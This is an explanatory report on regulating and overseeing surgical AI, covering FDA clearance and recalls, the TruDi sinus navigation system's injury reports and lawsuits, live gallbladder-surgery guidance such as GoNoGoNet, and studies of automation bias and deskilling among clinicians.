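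### Most surgical AI is a device anyway

Most surgical AI already fails the first criterion because it analyses medical images, so the time available for a decision rarely determines whether it counts as a device. Examples include software that marks anatomy in an endoscope picture and navigation software that works from a scan. The devices FDA lists include a program that builds a three-dimensional model of the airways to guide chest surgery.

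Software that predicts a fall in blood pressure from a continuous reading analyses a pattern, which FDA defines as repeated measurements. A single blood pressure result is ordinary medical information, but FDA treats even hourly readings of pulse and oxygen as a pattern. Systems that change a drug dose or move an instrument also conflict with the third criterion, because they act instead of recommending.

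That leaves a small group of products whose regulation could depend on how much time the user has. Suppose a program lists options for replacing lost blood, using only the latest laboratory result and the patient's record. If the maker sold it for use the day before surgery, it could meet all four criteria. If the maker sold the same program for use during heavy bleeding, FDA would regulate it, because the anaesthetist would have no time to review its reasoning.

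### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The maker picks an earlier device, called the predicate, and must show that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must raise no new kinds of safety question and leave the new device at least as safe and effective.

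The predicate doesn't have to use AI. Makers typically cite earlier devices with no AI capabilities, according to Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University and is quoted in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News. Updating an existing product this way is a long-established practice, but Everhart thinks AI adds new uncertainty, and he doubts that the FDA's traditional approach can ensure that AI devices are safe and effective.

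The comparison saves makers from proving again what regulators already know, which is sensible for a slightly improved clamp. But it need not show that a surgeon can catch the new device's errors in time. If nobody measured how quickly surgeons noticed the predicate's errors, the new device has no earlier result to match. Makers can also test software on stored images or recordings, but these tests measure how often the software is wrong, not whether a surgeon would notice the errors while operating.

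Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that surgeons will miss fewer errors. Suppose an older navigation display is wrong in 1 operation in 100, but the picture visibly freezes, so surgeons notice 9 errors out of 10. They miss an error in 1 operation in 1,000. A new AI version is wrong in only 1 operation in 200, but its errors look plausible and surgeons notice half of them. They now miss an error in 1 operation in 400, two and a half times as often as with the older display.

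FDA reviewers can ask a maker for usability tests with surgeons, and could in principle ask for timed tests. The agency has separate guidance for automatic drug controllers that covers human supervision more directly. In general, however, whether response time is tested depends on a reviewer recognising that time is a problem and asking for a test.

The FDA has lost many of the staff who assess AI in medical devices. According to a Reuters investigation, the agency's main unit for this work had about 40 staff in early 2025, and about 15 were then laid off or chose to leave during the Trump administration's cost-cutting. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Before the cuts, AI specialists tried to "break" a device's model by testing it in a variety of clinical situations, and they explained the technology to senior regulators.

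Two former employees told Reuters that the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers. The number of authorised AI devices had by then reached at least 1,357, twice the total through 2022. A spokesman for the health department, which includes the FDA, replied that the agency applied the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and was still recruiting specialists. That doesn't answer the concern about surgery, because those standards don't necessarily include a test of whether the surgeon can respond in time.

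### What recalls reveal after clearance

Device regulation also applies after sale. Manufacturers must report certain injuries and malfunctions to FDA. The unconfirmed reports about a sinus navigation system are examples. Manufacturers may also have to recall a product, which can mean correcting it in place, for example with a software update. These duties do not apply to software outside the device definition.

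Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They linked 60 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

About 97% of the devices went through their first year without a recall, so the 43% figure is not the share of AI devices that makers recalled within a year. The count of 182 exceeds the number of separate faults because the researchers counted each recall number once for every device it covered.

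Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. A delay that merely inconveniences a radiologist could make a warning useless during surgery, but the study doesn't report surgical devices separately. It also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. This supports requiring more testing before sale, but the researchers counted tests on existing datasets as validation, and a device can pass those tests before any surgeon has used it.

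*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43 of them. The sample came from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which had found reports of clinical performance studies for only 13 of the recalled devices.

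Ren and colleagues compared the devices' hazard of recall, roughly the chance of a recall at any given moment among devices not yet recalled. Devices with reported usage problems, such as staff not using the software as the maker expected, had about 3.3 times the hazard of those without. The estimate is very uncertain (95% range 0.97 to 10.7), so there may be no link. Usage problems could include clinicians having too little time to check an output, but they could equally include staff not following the manual.

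The result is clearer for devices that combine software with hardware, a group that includes many surgical systems. Makers had recalled 12.1% of these devices, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software, and the hazard of recall was about 4.5 times as high after adjustment. Devices with hardware can fail in more ways than software alone, so the AI did not necessarily cause the difference.

### Rules in preparation

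The FDA could still add requirements about time. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to complete two relevant guidance documents during the fiscal year ending in September 2027. One, in draft since January 2025, covers what makers of AI devices should submit. The other, in draft since September 2026, covers submissions for surgical robots.

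In August, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, and asked for comments on how to assess their risks before and after sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the discussion paper's two measures of risk: how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Neither directly measures the time available to correct an error, so a device that leaves the surgeon ten minutes to respond could receive the same rating as one that leaves ten seconds.

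## Sinus surgery navigation: checking a display the surgeon depends on

Sinus surgeons work next to the eyes, the brain and the arteries that supply it. They pass an endoscope and thin instruments up the nostril to open blocked sinuses, the air-filled spaces around the nose. Many use a navigation system that shows the tip of the instrument on a scan of the patient's head. The surgeon holds the instrument throughout and can ignore the display at any moment, so always has the power Article 14 requires to disregard or override the system. But a surgeon needs a reason to doubt the display before using that power, and may not have one until the patient bleeds.

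### From the scan to the position on screen

The TruDi Navigation System, which the American company Acclarent has sold since 2018, is a typical example. FDA's clearance summary from July 2023 describes how it works, and Allen, Talmadge and Citardi (2024), in *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery*, add details from real operations:

1. Before surgery, staff take a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray image) or a magnetic resonance scan and load it into the system.
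2. The surgeon registers the patient by moving a probe over the face. The software fits the points it collects, 276 on average in the study, to the face in the scan.
3. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument. The software calculates the tip's position from that current, and uses a tracker on the forehead to correct for head movements.
4. The screen shows the tip as an icon on three cross-sections of the scan and updates its position ten times a second.

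Each step can add an error. The scan shows the head as it was before surgery, including tissue that the surgeon has since removed. If the probe dents the skin during registration, or the points cover too little of the face, the match will be inaccurate. Interference can disturb the magnetic field, and a forehead tracker that slips will shift every later position. Even when everything works, an instrument moving at 10 mm per second travels 1 mm between updates.

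Registration errors can also grow with depth. If the match is exact at the bridge of the nose but rotated by one degree, it will be off by about 1.2 mm at a point 7 cm further back, roughly where the sphenoid, the deepest sinus, lies.

### How large the errors are, and how thin the walls

The important figure for the patient is the target registration error, the distance between the tip's true position at the surgical site and its position on the screen. Allen and colleagues measured it at 98 points in 20 patients, with the tip resting against a structure the surgeon could identify. The average was 0.93 mm, and four measurements in five were 1 mm or less. The largest was 3 mm, twice what they consider clinically acceptable.

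| Setting | Error of the displayed position |
|---|---|
| TruDi's specification | 2 mm (root mean square) |
| Bench test against a precise robot | 0.55 mm on average |
| Simulated operation | 1.2 mm on average |
| Real operations, senior surgeon registered the patient | 0.81 mm on average |
| Real operations, trainee registered the patient | 1.5 mm on average |

The specification is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared error, so individual errors can exceed it. For example, three errors of 1 mm and one of 3.6 mm would together meet it. Other systems perform similarly. *Navigation accuracy after automatic- and hybrid-surface registration* (2017) cites clinical accuracies from 0.5 to 2.77 mm, and says that surgery at the skull base requires better than 1 mm.

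Errors in everyday use may be larger than Allen and colleagues found. They worked at one institution, mostly used a fine probe, and relied on the manufacturer's engineers for the log data. They also measured the distance from the displayed tip to the nearest bone, which can hide an error along the bone's surface. If the tip touches a wall and the screen shows it on the same wall but 4 mm further back, the measured error is close to zero. The surgeon reduced this problem by choosing, when possible, points where the tip touched two or three structures at once.

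Even a millimetre of navigation error matters in sinus surgery. The internal carotid arteries, which supply most of the brain, run along the side walls of the sphenoid sinus. The bone in front of them is often less than a millimetre thick, and in some people parts of it are missing. The skull base, the bone beneath the brain, forms the roof of several sinuses and is at least as thin in places. If the display is off by 2 mm, an instrument that appears to be 2 mm from the artery could be pressing on its wall. *Skull-Base Surgery*, a 2023 review, warns that an error of millimetres can lead to catastrophic bleeding or a leak of the fluid around the brain.

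Operating without navigation is probably not safer, though. The same review cites a meta-analysis in which the odds of a major complication were about a third as high with navigation as without it (odds ratio 0.36, 95% range 0.18 to 0.75). Surgeons have good reason to trust these displays most of the time, which makes it harder for them to suspect an occasional error.

### What machine learning added in 2021

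Acclarent (2021) announced two features that use machine learning. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath calculates the shortest valid path that does not cross bone.

As Acclarent describes them, neither feature calculates the instrument's position. FDA's clearance summary lists the same magnetic tracking for the 2023 version as for the version cleared in 2020. A wrong position on the screen could therefore come from registration, tracking or conventional software, even if the machine learning worked correctly.

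The new features could still mislead a surgeon in other ways. If TruSeg places the edge of a structure 2 mm too far back, the alert comes 2 mm late even when the tracking is perfect, and the surgeon may assume from the silence that it is safe to continue. A tracking error of 1 mm in the same direction would make the alert 3 mm late.

The 2023 version let users correct mistakes in the labels by hand before the operation, when there is time. The FDA cleared it without clinical data. The maker had compared displayed positions with those of a robot, tested the software's functions, usability and delay, and run a simulated procedure. The summary gives no figure for how often surgeons notice a wrong position.

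### The injury reports

In February 2026, the Reuters investigation compared the reports that FDA had received before and after Acclarent added AI to TruDi. FDA had received seven malfunction reports and one injury report in the roughly three years TruDi was on the market without AI. Afterward, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these unconfirmed reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where TruDi allegedly showed the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. The reported injuries included a leak of fluid from around the brain through one patient's nose, a puncture in the base of another's skull made by a surgeon, and strokes in two patients after damage to a major artery.

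That is about nine times as many reports per year as before, which is a good reason to investigate. But it doesn't give the rate of problems, because nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons had used TruDi 2,000 times a year before the change and 18,000 times a year afterwards (both invented figures), the rate would have risen only from 1.3 to 1.4 reports per 1,000 operations.

The operations may also have become riskier. In January 2020, the FDA cleared TruDi for surgery at the skull base as well as in the sinuses. If surgeons adopted that use gradually, more of the dangerous operations would have taken place in the later period, with or without the AI.

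Reporting habits distort the count further. FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may concern one incident, and that they cannot establish blame by themselves. Publicity can raise the count. The law firm Morgan & Morgan, for example, invites enquiries on its *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits* page even from patients who are unsure whether the system was to blame. But some errors will be missing, because a surgeon who never suspects the display has no reason to report it.

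To show that the AI caused injuries, researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without the new features. TruDi's logs could help, since Allen and colleagues used them to replay what the system displayed. But the logs record only the system's estimate of where the instrument tip was, so researchers would need independent evidence of its actual position to detect an error.

A 2023 recall is better evidence that the display could be wrong. One version of the software showed the tip of a curette, a tool FDA (2020) had cleared for removing tissue, cartilage and bone, in the wrong place on the screen. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with that version until they had installed an update. FDA attributed the fault to a software design change and listed fluid leaks, impaired vision and skull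 base damage among the possible consequences. It did not mention AI or report any injuries from the fault.

### Two lawsuits and the companies' reply

The two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. The same surgeon operated on both.

Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, and that a clot formed. Her stroke became apparent only after she left the hospital. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

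Before suing, Ralph asked to question Acclarent under oath. She wanted to find out whether the cause was the surgeon's negligence, a mistake by the doctor monitoring her nervous system during the operation, or a defect in the navigation, particularly in its AI. A trial court granted her request, but an appeals court overturned that order in June 2024. Justice Walker (2024) found in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of the questioning would outweigh the burden on the company. The court did not decide whether TruDi was defective.

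Donna Fernihough alleges that her carotid artery "blew" during her operation in May 2023, and she had a stroke the same day. According to her complaint, Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, went ahead despite the surgeon's warning about unresolved issues, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave that warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. The 80% figure is hard to interpret unless we know what it measures. For a labelling program, it could mean that the software misnames one structure in five, or that its outlines overlap with an expert's by 80%.

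In January 2025, Ralph asked the court to order the surgeon, who was not a party to her suit, to hand over evidence, according to AI Incident Database's *Acclarent TruDi Navigation System Was Alleged to Have Misguided Sinus Surgery* (2026). Both cases were still under way in February 2026.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. FDA's 2020 clearance summary lists Biosense Webster (Israel), another Johnson & Johnson company at the time, as the manufacturer, which supports Acclarent's claim about distribution. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

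The companies are right that the reports do not prove causation. Surgeons injured carotid arteries in sinus surgery long before navigation existed, and two cases with the same surgeon cannot separate the device's effect from that of his technique. Acclarent also paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024. But Integra's description understates the reports, since most of those involving injuries allege a specific fault, that the screen showed a wrong position. The recall shows that TruDi could produce this fault with at least one instrument.

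### What a surgeon can check

The oversight problem remains even if TruDi injured nobody. An icon drawn to scale looks equally exact whether it is off by 0.5 mm or 3 mm. When a display is wrong but plausible, the first noticeable sign of the error may be bleeding, which leaves the surgeon no time to prevent the harm. Moving the instrument more slowly doesn't help, because the surgeon still has no reason to stop.

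The surgeon controls the pace, however, and can usually pause to check. The standard check is to touch a landmark, such as the bony wall between the nose and the eye, and see whether the icon appears on the same wall in the scan. This check needs no extra equipment and will expose a gross error, such as an icon in the middle of the eye socket. Allen and colleagues advise surgeons to keep checking throughout the operation.

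A display can pass this check and still be dangerously wrong. Touching a flat wall tests the tip's displayed distance from the wall but hardly tests its position along the wall, so the tip may be several millimetres deeper than it appears. The display can be accurate at a landmark near the front of the nose and still be off at the sphenoid. The forehead tracker may slip a minute after the check. Testing with the probe would not have exposed the fault behind the recall, because that fault affected the curette. Touching bone tests the tracking but not the labels that trigger TruSeg's alerts.

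Surgeons may also underestimate small errors. In the study by Allen and colleagues, a surgeon reviewed the saved images at a workstation and estimated an average error of 0.84 mm, compared with the measured 0.93 mm. The difference could be due to chance, but the surgeon had more time to look than anyone has during an operation.

Anatomical landmarks are least reliable in the patients who need navigation most. According to *Skull-Base Surgery*, the American professional body for ear, nose and throat surgeons endorses navigation for repeat operations, distorted anatomy and extensive polyps, among other cases. Earlier surgery may have removed the walls a surgeon would touch to check the display, and polyps can hide them.

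Surgeons can also consult the system's estimate of its accuracy, but this is a weak check because the estimate comes from the registration it is supposed to test. *Probe versus microscope* (Perwög, Bardosi and colleagues, 2018) explains that systems registered by matching pairs of points typically report only the error at those points. That error can be small even when the error deep in the head is large.

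A better check uses information that doesn't come from the scan or the tracker. The endoscope shows the tissue directly, but it can't show what is behind bone, and a wire or balloon inside a sinus may be out of view. Some skull base surgeons locate the carotid artery with a small Doppler ultrasound probe, which detects flowing blood. A second person watching the navigation screen adds much less, because if the display is wrong, both people see the same wrong position. According to Fernihough's complaint, an Acclarent representative was observing her operation at close range.

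## Live guidance in gallbladder surgery, and the evidence on automation bias

A sinus surgeon relies on a display because bone hides the arteries. In gallbladder surgery the camera shows the operating field directly, but surgeons occasionally misread it and cut the wrong structure, so several research groups have trained AI to colour the live video to show where cutting is safe. The surgeon can ignore the colours and usually stop to think. It is much less clear whether surgeons would notice if the colours were wrong, and most of the evidence comes from other branches of medicine.

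### Cutting the wrong duct

Surgeons usually remove the gallbladder through small incisions, using an endoscope and long instruments. To free it, they must clip and cut the cystic duct, a short tube that joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct, which drains the liver. A surgeon who confuses the two may cut the common bile duct instead. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of major bile duct injury at about 0.15–0.36% of operations, and at up to 1.5% with minor injuries and leaks included. These injuries can lead to infection, repeat operations and liver damage. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) cites a threefold rise in mortality at one year.

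In an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that Cosma and colleagues cite, the primary cause in 97% was a visual illusion rather than clumsiness. Typically, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct. This makes oversight somewhat circular, because the surgeon has to judge the software using the same perception it is meant to correct.

The standard precaution is the critical view of safety, which surgeons should obtain before they clip or cut either of the structures that enter the gallbladder. It has three parts:

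- The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder: the cystic duct and its artery.

Surgeons often do not obtain the complete view. In one set of 431 videos that Cosma and colleagues describe, it appeared in only 4.33%. Severe inflammation can make the view unsafe or impossible to obtain, and the surgeon may then have to remove only part of the gallbladder or switch to open surgery.

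The critical view is a natural place for oversight, because a surgeon who doubts the anatomy can change the camera angle or call a colleague before cutting. But reaching the view takes many small movements close to the ducts, and any of them can cause an injury before the surgeon pauses to check. Guidance during this stage has to be right from moment to moment.

### How GoNoGoNet colours the video

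GoNoGoNet, which the surgeon Amin Madani and colleagues developed, marks areas in green where dissection should be safe ("Go") and in red where it is likely to cause injury ("No-Go"). *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Fernicola, Palomba and colleagues, 2024) describes its training. The developers took about ten frames from each of 290 videos, all from before the surgeon clipped or cut anything. Three expert surgeons outlined the safe and dangerous areas on each frame, and a fourth reviewed the outlines. The model learned to classify every pixel as Go, No-Go or background. The Go area lies near the lower edge of the gallbladder, and the No-Go area lies deeper, towards the main ducts and the vessels of the liver.

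The colours therefore show where experts would be willing to cut in a picture like this one. They can't be relied on to locate the ducts, because fat and inflamed tissue may hide a duct from both the camera and the experts who drew the outlines.

Researchers score such models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the experts' area the model finds with how much of what it marks is correct. According to Cosma and colleagues, GoNoGoNet scored 0.70 for Go and 0.83 for No-Go in internal tests, and 0.58 and 0.80 on outside cases. Overall accuracy on the outside cases was 92%, probably in large part because background pixels make up most of each picture. The model found only 52% of the experts' safe area. Together with the F1 score, this implies that roughly a third of what it coloured green lay outside that area, though the exact share depends on how the researchers averaged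 the frames.

The F1 score gives equal weight to missing safe tissue, which delays the surgeon a little, and marking unsafe tissue green, which could lead the surgeon to injure a bile duct.

The developers also ran GoNoGoNet on recordings of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Surgeons touched tissue outside the green zone more often in the operations with an injury, so the colours track risky behaviour. But the movements that caused the injuries fell in red, uncoloured and green areas, so staying within the green zone would not have prevented all of them.

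### A safe zone that follows the instrument

In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), including Madani, found a more worrying fault in a model of this type. It had partly learned to mark the area around the instrument as safe. The dataset was broad, with 2,627 images from 289 videos and 136 institutions in 37 countries, but 2,473 of the images contained instruments, and competent surgeons mostly hold their instruments where it is safe to cut.

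To measure this, the team picked pairs of frames in which the instrument had moved but the tissue had hardly changed. A perfect model would colour both frames identically. The overlap between the two predictions averaged 0.87 out of 1 and fell to 0.67 in the worst of 23 clips. Light had a similar effect, because surgeons point the lamp where they are working. When the researchers brightened part of the predicted safe zone, the model changed 5% of the pixels it had marked as dangerous to safe.

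Pasting pictures of instruments into random places during training raised the average overlap to 0.91 and the worst case to 0.76. Similar training with random patches of light cut the 5% figure to 1.5%. Ordinary testing had not revealed the fault because the test images came from the same kind of surgery and contained the same pattern. Scores on those images hardly changed after the repair.

This may be the most awkward error for oversight that a guidance system could make. A surgeon who has mistaken the bile duct for the cystic duct will bring the instrument to the wrong place, and the green may spread there too. The surgeon then sees what looks like independent agreement. Protserov and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for inexperienced surgeons, whose instruments stray more, but have not yet tested this.

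### Newer systems and the missing trials

Models can now process surgical video fast enough for live use. In November 2021, Mascagni and colleagues ran several models at about 60 frames a second during three gallbladder operations, but deliberately kept the results from the surgeons. Since then, a few groups have shown live output to the operating team. One system that checks for the critical view agreed with the surgeon in 33 of 34 operations where the surgeon reported obtaining it, and in all six where the surgeon did not. Six negative cases are too few to show that the system would reliably catch a surgeon who claimed the view too early. The system was also judged only against the surgeon's own report.

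Some systems with high overall accuracy still have serious weaknesses. Cosma and colleagues describe a detector for the common bile duct, used with a fluorescent dye, that was 94% accurate on short clips. Only 31 of the 499 clips lacked a visible duct, and the detector wrongly reported one in 25 of those 31.

Pituitary surgeons have also tried live colouring. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery*, published in October 2026, reports that the system worked in six of eight planned operations without measurably distracting the surgeon. Staff criticised its accuracy at the carotid arteries and its behaviour when an instrument was in view, which is when a surgeon would most need it.

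Cosma and colleagues assessed 39 studies of gallbladder models. Twenty-four had gone no further than offline or internal tests, six had reached live use, and one had followed a system after hospitals adopted it. That system, SurgSmart, scores surgeons on the critical view, and 15 of 18 surgeons improved. None of the 39 studies showed fewer bile duct injuries, and by 15 August 2026 no one had published a trial that randomly assigned live operations to AI or no AI and compared clinical outcomes.

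A trial in Toronto should fill part of the gap. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), surgeons in one group can see GoNoGoNet's colours and written feedback from a second model, and can switch either off. Independent experts then judge from the video whether the surgeon obtained the critical view. The trial was due to finish in July 2026. TrialX lists 10 surgeons or fellows and 50 patients, which is enough to test whether guidance helps surgeons obtain the view but far too few to test whether it reduces injuries. At a rate of 0.4%, the expected number of injuries among 50 patients is 0.2. To detect a halving of that rate, a trial would need nearly 12,000 patients in each group, by the usual statistical conventions. Regulators may wait a long time for proof that guidance prevents injuries, so tests of how surgeons respond to errors are all the more useful.

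### What surgeons expect from the software

For *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues showed GoNoGoNet videos to 20 operating-room staff, ten of them surgeons, and asked how they would use it. (The abstract reports 22 interviews.) One surgeon hoped it would create a "slow-down moment" during a routine case, when attention drifts. Another feared being "falsely reassured" that they were in the green zone and then injuring the duct. Some wanted the colours on all the time, others only on request or near danger. These are opinions about a demonstration, but the choice of display affects oversight, because colours that are always on give the surgeon no moment to judge the anatomy without them.

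Experience with an installed product was less exciting. *Gaps Between Surgeon Expectations and Real-World Effects of Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence* (Maikhuri, 2026) summarises a January 2026 study in JAMA Surgery, in which Thornton and colleagues interviewed 30 surgeons and 17 implementation leaders at three academic centres. The product, the Operating Room Black Box, records operations, flags cases for review and rates whether teams follow the safety checklist, but it doesn't guide the surgeon during the operation. Users found that the AI needed much more training before it was usable, had limited ability to predict complications and yielded little research, and that getting at the data was slow. Of the surgeons, 57% were neutral about the product, 37% favourable and 7% negative.

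The study provides little evidence about automation bias because nobody was following live advice. It shows that a hospital can install surgical AI with plans for review and improvement but struggle to get usable information from it. Oversight that depends on reviewing recordings has the same problem.

### Do surgeons catch wrong guidance?

A direct test of automation bias would show surgeons deliberately wrong colours, in a simulator or on recorded video, and count how many followed them. No such experiment appears to have been published for live surgical guidance. Cosma and colleagues recommend that future studies measure, among other outcomes, recovery from deliberately chosen model failures.

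The nearest surgical experiment, which used real AI output, is reported in *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* (2023). Endo, Tokuyasu and colleagues showed four beginners and four experts 20-second clips from 20 operations. Each surgeon marked the ducts, watched the clip again with the AI's markings and could then change the answer. They changed 43 of 160 answers. A panel judged that 30 of the changes were safer, 12 were irrelevant to the first cut and one, by a beginner, was more dangerous.

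That is encouraging evidence that surgeons listen to the AI, but it doesn't show that they can tell when to ignore it. In earlier tests, the model's markings overlapped with an expert's by only 0.53 out of 1 for the main duct and 0.21 for the cystic duct. The results don't separate the clips in which the model was wrong, so it is unknown how often the surgeons rejected a bad marking.

In a much larger study, *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five videos of bowel operations with or without AI highlighting. Three of the videos contained a real injury. Each video played once, at normal speed, so the surgeons had to respond in something like real time, clicking when they thought an injury had occurred. The last two columns count only correct answers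 given during the 10 to 18 seconds of movements that caused the injury.

| Injury | Recognised at all, with AI | Recognised at all, without AI | Recognised as it happened, with AI | Recognised as it happened, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% | 18.7% | 4.0% |
| Pancreas | 77.3% | 70.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

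The highlighting clearly helped with the ureter (the tube from the kidney to the bladder), and it didn't significantly increase false alarms in the two videos without injuries. But even with the ureter coloured in, about four in five surgeons failed to report the injury while it was happening. They had nothing to do except watch, and they knew some videos contained an adverse event.

Surgeons were told to click when an injury had occurred, not when they saw one coming, which made the task harder in one respect. A surgeon holding the instrument would also feel the tissue and know what the next movement was meant to do. Still, the result is relevant to response time, because just noticing an injury can take longer than 10 seconds or never happen. The team included the highlighting software's maker, though the injuries were real and the assignment was random.

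*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment on written advice, in which Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate chatbot answers to 15 complex cardiac cases. The surgeons then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from approval to disapproval and only 2.59% the other way. Before seeing the expert answers, they had tended to accept reasoning that was plausible but wrong, even though they were working at a desk rather than operating.

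### Wrong advice in other branches of medicine

Researchers outside surgery have tested automation bias by deliberately planting errors in AI advice. In the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases with chatbot advice that they were free to ignore. For half the physicians, the advice contained errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnosis, against 84.9% for the group with correct advice. Random assignment makes this a cleaner measure than most, but the difference still combines the effect of receiving wrong advice with the effect of receiving less correct advice.

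A mammography study tested the effect of wrong advice more directly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 examinations and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's answer came first, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). The least experienced pair followed it in 41.7% of readings, and the most experienced pair in 30.0%.

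An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, rating 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

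Doctors may also fail to learn from the results of following bad advice. Viñas, Matute and Blanco studied 223 physicians who saw an AI's classifications and what happened to the patients. Viñas told DHInsights that in one experiment, patients healed at the same rate with and without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice. They did no better than lay people in an earlier study. She attributes this partly to causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when it doesn't.

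This finding probably carries over to surgery better than the others because it doesn't depend on how fast anyone reads a scan. If bile duct injuries occur in 0.4% of operations, a surgeon using a useless overlay would still finish 249 operations in 250 without this injury, and it would be natural to give the overlay some of the credit.

### What carries over to an operation

Nearly all of these readers worked without meaningful time pressure. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) added it in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, before and after seeing AI advice. Wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the wrong advice.

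The evidence is mixed for the common assumption that time pressure makes people defer to machines more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task, and notes that the difficulty of checking the output may also matter. Checking is hard in gallbladder surgery because the surgeon may have to dissect further to find out whether tissue marked green is safe to dissect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

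Surgeons may do better than the laboratory figures suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker bias in studies where experts did a task from their own job. Many of the studies with strong bias had used online workers with no stake in the answer, whereas surgeons have a great deal at stake. The planted error rate of 30% is also unrealistically high, but a lower rate could strengthen the bias as well as weaken it, since people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

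Expertise reduces automation bias without removing it, and a plausible error is enough to produce it. Both findings apply to the operating room, though the exact percentages shouldn't be applied there. The mammography experts were doing their own job and weren't handling instruments, yet they still followed wrong advice in about three readings out of ten.

### Losing the skill to work without it

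Automation bias affects a decision while the advice is on the screen, so researchers can test for it by planting an error in the advice. Loss of skill shows when the advice is gone, and it can happen even if every recommendation was correct. To test for it, researchers have to switch the system off after months of use.

A Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, came close to doing that. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, reports that detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% among 1,443 patients. The article describes the higher figure as detection with AI, but both rates come from colonoscopies without it, before and after the clinics introduced the technology. That makes the result more worrying, because it means that unaided detection fell.

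Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suspects that doctors had got used to waiting for the green box that marks a possible growth. He compares them to drivers who depend on satellite navigation. The team collected no data on what caused the drop, and the study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of it.

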